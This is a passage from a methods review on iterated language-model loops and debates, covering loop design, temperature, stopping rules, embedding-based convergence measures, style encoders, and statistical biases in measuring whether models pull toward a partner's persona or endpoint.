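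If each prompt asks the model to reply to the previous output, the loop becomes a conversation, often between two copies of the same model. Each turn has to respond to the previous one but doesn't need to keep its content, so a reply loop constrains the text about as little as a "continue" loop does.

Some instructions can keep a loop from settling. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, ran two loops of 50 rounds with the same small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, and the same opening sentence about music. In one loop, the model rewrote the sentence to sound slightly more natural. In the other, it summarised the text and then negated its main idea, and this loop never settled. On a scale adjusted to match human judgements, the similarity between successive texts averaged above 0.85 in the rewriting loop and below 0.5 in the negating loop.

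The contrast is clear, but it is based on a single opening sentence. Kaplanski also used a summarise-and-negate instruction, with GPT-4o mini, and classed that loop as collapsing into a narrow set of texts, so the instruction alone doesn't determine how a loop ends.

### One model or several

A loop with one model is the right choice for questions about that model's personas, because mixing models can create a blend that belongs to neither. Perez and colleagues ran loops that alternated between Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the attractor often, though not always, lay between those of the two models alone. Such a result could be mistaken for mode interpolation within one model, but it came from combining two models with different tendencies. The same caution applies to debates between different models.

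Mixing models doesn't guarantee variety either. Wang and colleagues alternated among four models and still found two-step cycles. The other models' paraphrases also became more predictable to Llama 3 8B over successive rounds, which suggests that the models tended toward similar wordings. When Geng and colleagues alternated GPT-4o mini with DeepSeek V4 Flash, some sentences still recurred. Alternating between prompts gave more distinct sentences than a single prompt did, but didn't eliminate repeats.

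The choice between a base model and a post-trained one also matters. Perez and colleagues compared both versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. Post-training moved the attractors for length and difficulty towards shorter, more difficult texts but barely moved those for toxicity and positivity. It also seemed to strengthen the toxicity attractor and weaken the difficulty attractor.

### Temperature

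Greedy decoding tends to produce short cycles in wording and, by the earlier calculation, mode collapse in persona. Sampling keeps the wording changing. Geng and colleagues tested this on 450 opening sentences from book summaries, film scripts and news articles, using GPT-4o mini and three small open models. For GPT-4o mini, switching between greedy decoding and sampling changed the number of distinct sentences far more than switching between two rephrasing prompts did.

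Some runs kept repeating themselves even with sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, Qwen2.5-7B was still alternating between its two sentences about a prologue after 50 rounds. From the same opening, Llama 3.1 8B produced longer and longer statements about how a prologue lays a solid foundation for later events. Longer opening sentences usually led to more variety, presumably because they can be reworded in more ways. The correlation between length and the number of distinct outputs reached 0.64 for GPT-4o mini on book summaries but was close to zero for some models on film scripts.

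Wang and colleagues found that cycles persist at high temperatures, which is compatible with these results because they measured similarity, while Geng and colleagues counted exact repeats. A run can produce a new sentence every round, with each one close to one of two versions.

More randomness can even strengthen an attractor. When Perez and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama 3 8B, attraction became stronger for the "rephrase" and "take inspiration" instructions but not for "continue". They suggest that a higher temperature weakens the influence of the original text, which matters only if the instruction was keeping the output close to that text.

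A temperature of 1 with top-p sampling turned off is the best starting point for comparison with the theory, because the program then draws from the model's own probabilities. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, enough to make up a set share of the probability. In their main sampling experiments, all three teams used temperatures between 0.6 and 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9 or 0.95, and both settings shift probability toward the likelier tokens.

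### Number of rounds

The number of rounds a loop needs depends on what has to settle. Wu and colleagues' abstracts took two or three rounds to settle, while Tacheny's preliminary rewriting runs took 20 to 30. Perez and colleagues estimated attractor positions from the first ten rounds and found, by visual inspection, that these estimates predicted the scores at round 50 well.

Exact wording can take far longer to settle. Geng and colleagues extended their GPT-4o mini runs to 500 rounds at a temperature of 0.7. In the last 50 rounds, 66 to 76 per cent of the runs, depending on the type of text, still produced at least one new sentence, and only 5 to 11 per cent had narrowed to three or fewer sentences.

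The researchers also used the first half of each run to estimate the probabilities of moving between common sentences. The long-run frequencies implied by those estimates predicted the second half slightly worse than the first half's frequencies did. The runs had not reached a steady state even after 500 rounds, so we can't treat their endpoints as the long-run distribution in Griffiths and Kalish's theorem.

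For a study of voice, 50 rounds is a reasonable first choice because short loops can leave apparent blends. A few much longer runs can serve as a check.

### A minimum protocol

**Several starting texts, each with several seeds.** Kaplanski ran the same prompt twice with nothing changed except the random draws, and in the main transcript loop the two runs ended in different clusters of texts about 35 per cent of the time. With one run per starting text, a researcher could easily mistake such chance differences for effects of the text. With many seeds but only one text, other openings would go untested. Crossing the two separates the possibilities:

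| Runs from the same text | Runs from different texts | Likely ending |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Mode collapse, or mode interpolation if the shared voice is a blend |
| Differ | Show the same mix of endings | Per-run commitment decided by chance, or preserved diversity if runs keep switching |
| Agree | Differ | Per-run commitment decided by the starting text |

Perez and colleagues used 20 starting texts and five seeds for each condition, which is a good example to follow. If a second persona appears in 5 per cent of runs, the chance of missing it is 60 per cent with ten independent runs but less than 1 per cent with 100. Runs that share a starting text aren't fully independent, so adding texts usually helps more than adding seeds. Some texts should be written in each persona the researcher expects to find, and some in none of them. At temperature zero, seeds make almost no difference,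 so the variety has to come from the texts.

As a control, the researcher gives the model each starting text many times with the same instruction, each time in a fresh context, and never feeds an output back in. If persona A appears as often in these single answers as in the loop's final outputs, the feedback has not made it more common.

Perez and colleagues made a similar comparison by testing the 100 first-round texts in each condition against the 100 texts from each later round. In most conditions the distributions moved further apart over the rounds, but this happened less often for "rephrase". For some properties, then, they could have learned almost as much from a single answer as from the loop.

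Resampling tests whether the feedback matters, while another control keeps the feedback and replaces the model. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked language models to modify short programs 300 times in a row. In 87 per cent of runs, more than 93 per cent of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. The programming language was small, so repeats might have been unavoidable. The researchers therefore ran 150 chains in which a conventional algorithm replaced random parts of the program. These did not converge to a comparable degree, so repeated editing alone doesn't explain the convergence.

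**Fixing the stopping rule in advance** helps because someone who stops a run when it looks settled will tend to stop on a plateau. At one setting of Tacheny's cluster detector, the rewriting run stayed in one cluster until round 18 and in another from round 21 to the end. An observer who stopped at round 15 would have reported the wrong endpoint. Some of Wu and colleagues' runs also started changing again after a round that changed nothing. At the default temperature, 94 per cent of runs had at least one such round, but only 56 per cent were unchanged in the final round.

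Wu and colleagues' thresholds are a useful rule for wording, but they apply only to consecutive texts, so a run that alternates between two quite different paraphrases would never meet them. Comparing each text with those two and three rounds earlier would catch the cycles Wang and colleagues found. A study of personas also needs a rule about voice, since the wording may keep changing long after the voice has settled.

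The safest design is to give every run the same number of rounds and record when each one first meets the rule, without stopping it there. Runs that never meet the rule should stay in the results as unsettled, because leaving them out would make convergence look more common than it was.

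## Measuring convergence with embeddings

Twenty starting texts with five seeds each and 50 rounds per run produce 5,000 outputs, too many to compare by eye. A few easily computed measures on their embeddings show whether a run's outputs have stopped changing and whether separate runs end up with similar outputs. These measures are easy to misread because an embedding mixes a text's subject, length and voice in the same numbers.

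### Preparing the vectors

The researcher first cuts every run into blocks of equal length, each made of one output or several joined together. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no set topic, and treated every ten rounds as one block. They used an encoder model from OpenAI to turn each block into an embedding of 3,072 numbers. They split very long blocks, averaged the embeddings of the pieces and rescaled the result to a length of 1.

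The next step is to remove the topic. Two texts about buses have similar embeddings even if persona A wrote one and persona B the other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They then subtracted from each embedding e the average for its topic:

x = e − (average of e over all responses on the same topic)

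If the runs have no assigned topics, the same mean embedding can be subtracted from all of them. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used the mean of 2,065 messages from several models' dialogues.

Both studies averaged over several models, so subtracting the average left the features that distinguished one model's voice. In a study of a single model, subtracting the average of its own final blocks removes the persona those blocks share. It also makes the vectors add up to zero. If ten such vectors have equal length, the average cosine similarity between pairs is always −1/9, whether all ten runs ended near one persona or five ended near each of two. The average should therefore come from outside the runs, for example from texts on the same topic by people or other models.

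### Four measures

In the formulas below, e(r, t) is the prepared embedding of block t in run r, and n is the number of items compared.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the first block | 1 − cos(e(r, t), e(r, 1)) | How far is the run from where it began? |
| Distance between adjacent blocks | 1 − cos(e(r, t), e(r, t−1)) | Is the run still moving? |
| Cross-run similarity | Mean of cos(e(i, t), e(j, t)) over all n(n−1)/2 pairs of runs | Are the runs alike at this stage? |
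| Vendi score | exp(−Σ λₖ ln λₖ) | How many distinct items are there, in effect? |

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted the last measure from ecology, where a similar formula gives the effective number of species in a population. The λs are the eigenvalues of the n × n matrix of similarities between items, which has 1s on its diagonal, after every entry is divided by n. They are never negative and add to 1, and each gives the share of the collection that lies along one independent direction. If all the items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If every pair has a similarity of 0, each eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

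If the items are the final blocks of different runs, the score counts distinct endings. It can also measure how varied one run is at a given stage, if the items are the outputs within one block. Wang and colleagues applied it to alternative paraphrases sampled at the same step and found that it fell as the paraphrases became more predictable. The score can't exceed the number of items, so comparisons need either equal numbers of items or scores divided by the number of items.

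### Ten runs

Put persona A at the point (1, 0) and persona B at (0, 1), so that the similarity between them is 0. Ten runs could end in these ways:

| Where the runs end | Cross-run similarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at A | 1 | 1 |
| Nine at A, one at B | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Five at A, five at B | 0.44 | 2 |
| All ten at the midpoint | 1 | 1 |

Ten runs make 45 pairs. With five runs at each of two personas, 20 pairs match and have a similarity of 1, while the other 25 have a similarity of 0, so the mean similarity is 20/45, or about 0.44. The matrix has two eigenvalues of 0.5, which give a Vendi score of exactly 2.

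The midpoint, rescaled to a length of 1, is (0.71, 0.71). Ten runs that all stop there are identical, just as ten runs at A are. So neither cross-run similarity nor the Vendi score can distinguish mode collapse from mode interpolation. Distinguishing them requires measuring where the runs lie along the line between the two personas.

The distance between adjacent blocks shows whether the runs have settled or keep switching, because it stays near 0 in settled runs and jumps to 1 whenever a run switches. The five-to-five result can't show this because it describes the runs at a single point.

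With many personas, the Vendi score is more informative than the average similarity. If a large set of runs divides evenly among 20 personas, the average similarity is about 0.05. With 40 personas it is about 0.025, a difference that would be easy to miss, while the Vendi score doubles from 20 to 40.

Researchers commonly use three runs, which give a rough estimate of cross-run similarity. Kong and colleagues made six runs per model and estimated an average standard error of 0.066 with three runs and 0.033 with all six. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent observations, since each run appears in nine of them.

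### What counts as similar

Real encoders rarely give texts from different personas a similarity of 0, the value used in the example. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) found that every embedding from a given encoder contains nearly the same average vector, μ. For embeddings of length 1, the expected similarity between two randomly chosen texts is the square of μ's length. That length was 0.19 for the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 0.85 for e5-large-instruct, so random pairs would have an average similarity of about 0.04 with the first and 0.72 with the second.

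An encoder of the second kind would distort the ten-run example. If A and B had a similarity of 0.72 instead of 0, five runs at each would give a cross-run similarity of 0.84 and a Vendi score of 1.5. A reader who expected unrelated texts to score 0 would probably interpret these scores as mode collapse.

The same problem appears in ordinary documents. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, found a median similarity of 0.833 between arbitrary pairs of papers. The median fell to −0.010 after the researchers subtracted the mean embedding, removed the direction of greatest variation, and rescaled each dimension.

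Subtracting a topic average also removes μ, because the topic average contains it. Ren and colleagues slightly preferred to remove only the part of each embedding that points along μ. This improved classification for 29 of the 38 encoders they tested and made it clearly worse for none, although they had deliberately favoured encoders with a large μ. Whitening, a stronger correction that gives every direction the same variance, lowered the average score of each of the five encoders they tried it on. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures and found cosine the best simple choice for encoders that spread their variance evenly. Measures based on the ranking of the numbers within each embedding did better when a few directions dominated.

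A ratio also needs a reference value, so it doesn't solve the problem of scale. Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's own endpoints. They interpreted values above 1 as a sign that the model had its own region, and all the models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. However, the distance between two groups includes the spread within each, so this ratio can't fall below 1, and two identical groups score 2. The plotted paths, which start together and separate over the debate, are better evidence for their conclusion.

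Small distances can also matter. Kong and colleagues sorted each model's blocks into clusters and found that runs often stayed in one cluster for long stretches, even though the cluster centres were only 0.16 apart on average. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, one cluster was about clarifying tasks and the other about feedback and learning. The method always returned at least two clusters, so finding them proves little, but the tendency of runs to stay in one cluster suggests that they can differ in a stable way even when cross-run similarity is high.

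Repeating a measurement with a second encoder helps show whether the result depends on the choice of encoder. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) measured how closely each turn of a debate resembled earlier arguments. Debates in Arabic, Spanish, French and Russian seemed less repetitive than English ones with one encoder but more repetitive with two others. Only Chinese differed from English in the same direction with all three. Within a language, the encoders ranked the turns fairly consistently, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.83, so they differed mainly in the overall level of similarity. Comparisons made with one encoder are therefore safer than absolute values, and safer still if another encoder gives the same direction. Ko and Geiping's finding of separate endpoint regions held with a second encoder.

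### Block length

Longer blocks look more alike, even when the model hasn't changed, because averaging cancels the differences between individual outputs. If pairs of outputs have an average similarity of s, both within and between blocks, then the averages of two blocks of m outputs have a similarity of about ms/(1 + (m − 1)s). With s = 0.3, the averages of two blocks of ten have a similarity of 0.81.

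Kong and colleagues measured how far later messages were from the first message in model conversations and in Reddit discussions. The models stayed closer to their first message by 0.327 on average. Adjusting for message length reduced this gap to 0.250 or 0.209, depending on the adjustment method, so length accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of it.

Blocks can also hide a cycle. If a run alternates between A and B every round, a ten-round block contains five outputs of each, and its average lies midway between them. Every block then looks the same, as if the run had settled on a blend. Embedding single outputs as well as blocks reveals the alternation.

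### A flat line

When the distance from the first block stops rising, the run has reached a steady state by that measure, but its output hasn't necessarily become less varied. In the Reddit discussions, the average distance from the first comment was 0.690 at the second comment and 0.748 at the ninety-second. The distance barely rose, even though the comments were varied, because each differed from the first by about the same amount.

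The model conversations in Kong and colleagues' study also levelled off. Over the last 500 rounds, blocks were on average 0.19 from the first block, with no clear upward trend. This distance doesn't show whether the range of content had shrunk, so the researchers also sampled ten 16-token snippets from the early and late parts of every run and calculated the Vendi score. It fell from about 7.2 to 7.0 out of a possible 10, a small change that was probably not due to chance.

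A topic model, which sorts texts by the words they contain and uses no embeddings, showed a larger change. The effective number of topics per block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. So the conversations narrowed, more clearly in subject matter than in the variety of short snippets, though neither measure was designed to detect voice.

The distance between adjacent blocks has the opposite weakness, because it can stay small while a run drifts far. If an embedding turns by 5 degrees per block, the adjacent distance is only 0.004, but after 18 blocks the embedding is at right angles to where it began. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, used adjacent similarity alone as a stopping rule. Their loop alternated between a model that draws pictures and one that describes them,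 and stopped once two consecutive descriptions or pictures were similar enough. That rule would stop a slowly drifting run too early, and it misses alternating runs just as Wu and colleagues' thresholds do. Plotting the distance from the first block alongside the adjacent distance reveals the drift.

### Gibberish

Incoherent text can make runs look either more or less alike. Kong and colleagues trained one model with a reward for moving away from its earlier outputs, and the distance between its runs rose significantly. In the transcripts, each run had degenerated into nonsense, repeating its own small set of words and symbols. At very high temperatures, incoherent text instead made runs look more alike, perhaps because the encoder gives most gibberish similar embeddings.

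Measuring distance from the first block can exaggerate such effects. In the reward experiment, the trained model's distance from its first block was 0.403 greater than the untrained model's. Measured from the second block, the difference shrank to 0.094 and was no longer statistically significant. The run had made one large jump near the start, which added to the later distances from the first block.

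Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score alongside a separate measure of quality, and the same applies to the three distance measures. One such measure that takes little compute is the compression ratio, which is the size of a text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. The ratio is unusually high for repetitive text and unusually low for random characters. It should be compared with the ratio for ordinary text of the same length and format, since longer texts tend to compress better. Counting new words also helps, because the vocabulary of the reward-trained runs stopped growing early, while that of the untrained runs kept growing.

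### Voice or subject

The most serious difficulty for a study of personas is that general-purpose encoders mainly capture what a text is about. In Kong and colleagues' conversations, the average distance between two messages was 0.412 when they were on the same topic and 0.677 when they were on different topics. If every run drifts from buses to the meaning of life, cross-run similarity will rise even if one run is wistful and another is cheerful.

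Style embeddings are meant to solve this. Most come from contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of some pairs of texts together and pushes others apart. The simplest kind pulls together texts by the same author, but authors tend to return to the same subjects, so the encoder can learn subject instead of style. CISR avoids this by training on Reddit posts in which the matching texts have the same author but different topics. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), CISR's training used the conversation or forum in which a post appeared as a stand-in for its topic. StyleDistance learns from artificial examples in which a language model has written nearly the same content in different styles.

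*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 models on 96 datasets related to style. One task used the similarity of two texts' embeddings to predict whether the same person wrote both, with 50 as a chance score and 100 as a perfect one. Topic helped identify the author in the easy pairs but not in the hard ones. Another task was to order texts by style to match an example, such as informal then formal, while ignoring a decoy that shared their topic but not their style.

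| Encoder | Learns mainly from | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Correct despite decoy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Texts with related meanings | 87 | 44 | 15 |
| LUAR-CRUD | Texts by the same author | 87 | 61 | 20 |
| CISR | Same author, different topics | 79 | 66 | 34 |
| StyleDistance | Same style, different content | 76 | 62 | 44 |

The general-purpose encoder in the first row did as well as an authorship encoder on the easy pairs but fell below chance on the hard ones, because its easy-pair score reflected topic rather than style. CISR's score fell much less, but a score of 66 means that, given a same-author pair and a different-author pair, it would rate the same-author pair as more similar only about two times in three. StyleDistance had an advantage in the decoy task because its training data overlapped with some of the tests. Without the overlapping datasets, its lead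 over CISR in ignoring content shrank to about two percentage points.

Style embeddings therefore separate voice from content better than general-purpose ones, but far from completely. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the two can be separated at all. For personas, complete separation might not be desirable, because an encoder that ignored content entirely could miss traits that are partly attitudes, such as A's habit of finding a moral in a late bus.

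It makes sense to run a general-purpose encoder alongside a style encoder. Runs that converge only under the general-purpose encoder may share a subject but not a voice, and runs that converge only under the style encoder may have settled on one voice while still changing the subject. A second style encoder probably adds less information. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) compared six style embeddings and found that their variance was distributed across directions in very similar ways, which suggests that they capture overlapping features. The evidence is indirect, because two encoders could have similar variance profiles and still respond to different features.

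The STEB tests cover human authors, genres, dialects and the detection of AI-written text, but not several personas within one model. Before relying on any encoder, a researcher can ask the model to write about the same ten subjects in each persona. The encoder is suitable for that study only if it places two texts by the same persona on different subjects closer together than two texts by different personas on the same subject.

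### Baselines, judges and reading

The control described earlier, with fresh contexts and no feedback, is the baseline for these measures. If its single answers have a cross-run similarity of 0.80 and the loop's final outputs have 0.82, feedback has increased similarity very little.

A human baseline instead measures how varied people are on the same task. Kong and colleagues took six questions from Reddit and let models continue each discussion for as many tokens as the people had written. Within each stretch of 20 short passages, the human text had a Vendi score of about 11 and the models' text a score of about 5. But many people contribute to a Reddit thread, while each simulated conversation had three participants. Adjusting statistically for the number of contributors shrank the gap by more than a quarter and made it much less certain. A crowd is also a demanding standard for a loop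 that runs a single model, and the comparison can't show whether feedback made the models' text less varied.

Another language model can score each output for traits such as wistfulness, cheerfulness or the habit of giving advice. These scores help show how the text changes as its embedding moves. Ko and Geiping found that when other models debated Claude Haiku, their outputs moved towards Haiku's region of the embedding space. The trait analysis linked this shift to the models adopting Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

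Kong and colleagues checked their embedding distances against ratings of similarity in meaning, and their method is a good example to follow. They chose 200 pairs of blocks across the whole range of distances and had two judge models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rate how similar the meanings were. The judges were given no information about the distances, the source models or the purpose of the study. When they rated 20 of the pairs again with the texts in reverse order, their ratings were stable. Pairs that were farther apart received lower similarity ratings, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. Kong and colleagues told the judges not to rely on similarities of style, so the check supports using these embeddings to measure meaning. A study of voice would need to repeat the check with that instruction reversed.

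No score replaces reading some of the text. In the transcripts, the reward-trained model's apparent diversity turned out to be nonsense. A useful sample includes the two most similar runs, the two least similar, a few random ones, and the blocks on either side of any sudden jump. Hiding the run and round numbers keeps the reader from seeing convergence just because they expect it.

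## Telling a blend from a collapse

Ten runs that all end in persona A have the same cross-run similarity as ten that all end in one blend of A and B. To tell these outcomes apart, a researcher needs reference points for both personas and a way to measure where a text lies between them. Ko and Geiping developed such measures for debates between different models, using each model's usual endpoint where a study of one model would use a persona. The measures are easy to adapt to personas, but some of them give results that look like blending even when none has happened.

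### Reference points from self-play

In each debate, one speaker received an argument for the proposal and the other an argument against it. The topics included the death penalty, school uniforms and space colonisation. Two copies of one model debated each other in self-play, and two different models did so in mixed play. A model's embedding at the end of self-play, minus the topic's average, was its reference endpoint for that topic. If GPT-4o mini ends at a different point on the same topic when it debates Claude Haiku, Haiku may have caused the difference.

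This works only if different models have different endpoints. Ko and Geiping's basin separation score can't show this by itself, because it is above 1 for any data, but its parts are informative. Let D be the distance between the centre of a model's endpoints and the centre of its nearest rival's, and let the spread of a group be the average squared distance of its endpoints from its centre. Then:

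separation = (D² + other model's spread + own spread) / own spread

The published scores and spreads are enough to calculate D. Nemotron, an Nvidia model, had the lowest score, 1.50. Its spread was 0.375, and the nearest other model, Gemini Flash, had a spread of 0.072, which gives a D² of about 0.115. If the two models had the same true centre, 20 independent topics would give a D² of about 0.024 by chance. So the centres differ, but they are only 0.34 apart, while Nemotron's endpoints are typically 0.61 from their centre.

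Two other diagnostics also point to broad regions with different centres. The variance between the models' centres was more than twice the model's own spread for Gemini Flash, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o mini, but smaller than the spread for the other five. (In a two-dimensional projection the same ratio was above 5 for every model, so plots of the endpoints exaggerate the separation.)

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping the projected endpoints by model gave 0.066, which is weak but higher than randomly shuffled labels would plausibly produce. Grouping them by topic gave −0.032, but the comparison means little because subtracting each topic's average had already removed most of the clustering by topic.

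### Measuring movement towards a partner

Take two models, X and Y, on one topic. Their self-play endpoints are x and y, and their endpoints after debating each other are x′ and y′.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Partnerward pull of X | (x′ − x)·(y − x) / ‖y − x‖² | How far did X move towards Y's usual endpoint? |
| Off-axis drift of X | ‖x′ − x − pull × (y − x)‖ / ‖y − x‖ | How far did X move in other directions? |
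| Pair contraction | 1 − ‖x′ − y′‖ / ‖x − y‖ | How much closer together did the two end? |
| Dominance of X over Y | Pull of Y − pull of X | Which model moved the other more? |

A pull of 0 means X ended level with its own self-play endpoint, and a pull of 1 means it ended level with Y's. Suppose the self-play endpoints x and y are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the mixed debate ends with X at (3, 4) and Y at (8, −2). X has a pull of 0.3 and a drift of 0.4, and Y has 0.2 for both. Along the line between x and y, the gap has halved from 10 to 5. But the models drifted to opposite sides of that line, so they are still 7.8 apart, and the contraction is only 22 per cent. X's dominance is −0.1, because Y moved X slightly more than X moved Y.

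Across the 17 pairings that Ko and Geiping report, mean contraction was 23.6 per cent. It was largest for GPT-4o mini paired with GPT-4.1 nano, at 68.0 per cent, and slightly negative for Grok 4.1 paired with Gemini Flash, at −1.3 per cent. In 13 pairings the 95 per cent interval lay entirely above zero. Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5 were paired twice, once in each order, which provides a small replication. Contraction was 9.0 per cent in one order and 11.7 per cent in the other, and Qwen was dominant both times, by 0.23 and 0.26.

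Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.665, although nano had only one partner. For each model, 98 to 100 per cent of endpoints had a pull between 0 and 1. Off-axis drift averaged 0.82, so the models typically moved further sideways than towards their partners.

Some habits also spread between models. A judge model scored every turn for traits such as flattery and meta-commentary (remarks about the conversation itself). Haiku scored 0.33 for meta-commentary in self-play, and Qwen, the next highest of the models discussed, scored 0.12. Partners' meta-commentary scores rose by an average of 0.15 when they debated Haiku. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku's turns included a question about whether the two speakers had really tested their consensus, and Gemini Flash Lite's turns began to include similar analysis of the conversation. Flattery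 scores rose most, by 0.12, among Gemini Flash Lite's partners.

Copies of Grok arguing for and against a proposal ended near each other in the embedding space, even though their stated positions stayed far apart.

### Pull without influence

Measured pull is biased upwards. Suppose that X ignores Y completely. On this topic, X's true endpoint is p and Y's is q, at a distance D from each other. Each debate ends some random distance from the true endpoint, with a mean squared error of s², and the errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ are independent:

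x = p + e₁, y = q + e₂, x′ = p + e₃

The top of the pull formula is then (e₃ − e₁)·(q − p + e₂ − e₁). Every product in it averages zero except e₁·e₁, which averages s². The bottom averages D² + 2s². So, without any influence at all:

expected pull ≈ s² / (D² + 2s²)

The bias arises because the error in x enters the formula twice. If x is, by chance, unusually far from Y, a second debate will probably end closer to Y, regardless of the partner. Statisticians call this mathematical coupling. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level and the Modulatory Effects of Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation Techniques* describes how it makes changes from a baseline correlate negatively with the baseline, even in random data.

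The same assumptions give approximate values for the other measures:

| Distance between true endpoints | Pull | Off-axis drift | Contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0 |
| s | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2s | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 3s | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0 |

In Ko and Geiping's mixed play, pull averaged 0.48 and drift 0.82 across the seven models. Both are close to the values in the first row, where two models have identical true endpoints and don't influence each other. An uninfluenced model would show Haiku's pull of 0.266 if D were about 1.3 times s. Such a model's expected pull always lies between 0 and 0.5, so finding nearly every endpoint between 0 and 1 doesn't demonstrate blending.

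In their appendices, Ko and Geiping correct drift for a similar problem, but not pull. They calculate how much drift appears when a self-play endpoint from another topic replaces the mixed-play endpoint. This gives 0.752, compared with the observed 0.817, so most of the drift is ordinary variation between topics. For pull, they give bootstrap intervals, which come from recalculating the average on random resamples of the data. These intervals show how precise the average is but do not correct its bias.

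### Which results survive

Contraction avoids the noise problem as long as mixed debates are no less variable than self-play, because its expected value without influence is then about zero. But it compares two endpoints from the same mixed debate with two from separate self-play conversations. If a debate about school uniforms turns to the cost of clothes, both speakers will end up discussing clothes, and their embeddings will be closer for that reason alone. Subtracting the topic's average can't remove this effect, because the change of subject happened in only one conversation. Part of the 23.6 per cent may therefore reflect shared subject matter.

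The size of the noise affects pull and dominance. The published spreads give a rough upper limit on the noise because they include both random variation and real differences between topics. When the two models have different amounts of noise, the numerator of the formula uses X's own noise and the denominator uses the sum of both plus D². Even if all the spread were noise, GPT-4.1 nano's expected pull towards GPT-4o mini would be at most about 0.55. The observed pull of 0.665 (interval 0.586 to 0.742) is higher, so GPT-4o mini probably influenced nano.

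Haiku's dominance over Gemini Flash is stronger evidence. Noise makes a model with widely varying endpoints look more easily moved. Haiku's endpoints were spread four times as widely as Gemini's, so noise alone should make Haiku appear to move more, by as much as 0.33. But Gemini moved more than Haiku, by 0.48. Haiku also clearly dominated GPT-4o mini, Nemotron and Grok, by 0.51, 0.54 and 0.26, and differences in noise can't explain these gaps either. Haiku's dominance over Qwen was only 0.04, with an interval that included zero.

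Smaller dominance scores are less reliable. When Ko and Geiping averaged the endpoints over topics before doing the calculation, the direction of dominance reversed in 7 of the 17 pairings, and mean contraction rose to 44.0 per cent. But Haiku had the strongest influence on its partners in all four versions of a related calculation.

The noise in the reference endpoints doesn't affect the trait scores, so the result on the spread of meta-commentary also holds. But the meta-commentary could still be a direct response to what Haiku wrote, because a model that answers a question about the conversation is commenting on it whether or not its voice has changed.

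The separate endpoint regions and the pattern of contraction across the pairings both held with a second encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2. But this general-purpose encoder did poorly on the style tests of Rivera Soto and colleagues, so the agreement is weak evidence about voice.

*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) provides better evidence that models adopt a partner's style, because it controls for chance resemblance. The researchers had 16 open models take over one speaker's part in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. They compared each reply with the turn before it on features such as the rate of pronouns, articles and other function words, which depend relatively little on the topic. If the two rates are a and b, their agreement is 1 − |a − b|/(a + b), so rates of 8 and 6 per cent give 0.86.

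As a baseline, Blevins and colleagues replaced the reply with a random utterance from the same collection. The models' average agreement on function words was higher than the baseline in 44 of 48 combinations of model and collection. Base models adapted more than post-trained ones on several features.

The baseline is imperfect because a model can beat it without adapting to its partner. For instance, a model whose replies are always of average length will match most turns better than a random utterance does. A stricter control uses the same model's replies to a different partner. In the debates, this would mean calculating X's pull towards Y from a debate between X and a third model, Z. Noise in x and y biases this figure and the one from the debate with Y equally, so the difference between them is the effect specific to Y.

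Another solution is to run self-play twice on each topic with different seeds, giving x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂. The pull is then the average over topics of (x′ − x₁)·(y₁ − x₂), divided by the average of (y₁ − x₁)·(y₂ − x₂). No error appears twice in either product, so the bias disappears from both averages. The same formula works for personas, with sample texts by A and B in place of the self-play endpoints.

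### Halfway, or half the runs at each end

In ten runs of a single-model loop, with persona A at 0 and persona B at 1, the mean pull is 0.5 if every run settles halfway, but also if five runs settle on A and five on B. As with the attractor positions that Perez and colleagues calculated, we can distinguish the blend from the split only by plotting the individual runs.

Averaging embeddings before calculating the pull also hides the difference. Ko and Geiping averaged endpoints within each topic, so their published pulls can't rule out that some debates ended near one model's usual endpoint and some near the other's.

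Psychologists have met this problem in mouse-tracking experiments, where participants move the cursor from the bottom of the screen to one of two boxes at the top. The average path may bend towards the wrong box because both answers were competing in every trial, but *Pushing forward in embodied cognition* notes that a small subset of trials can produce the same average path. *Movement tracking of psychological processes*, a tutorial for the mousetrap software, shows how to draw every path as a faint line in one plot and offers two statistical checks for whether the paths form separate groups.

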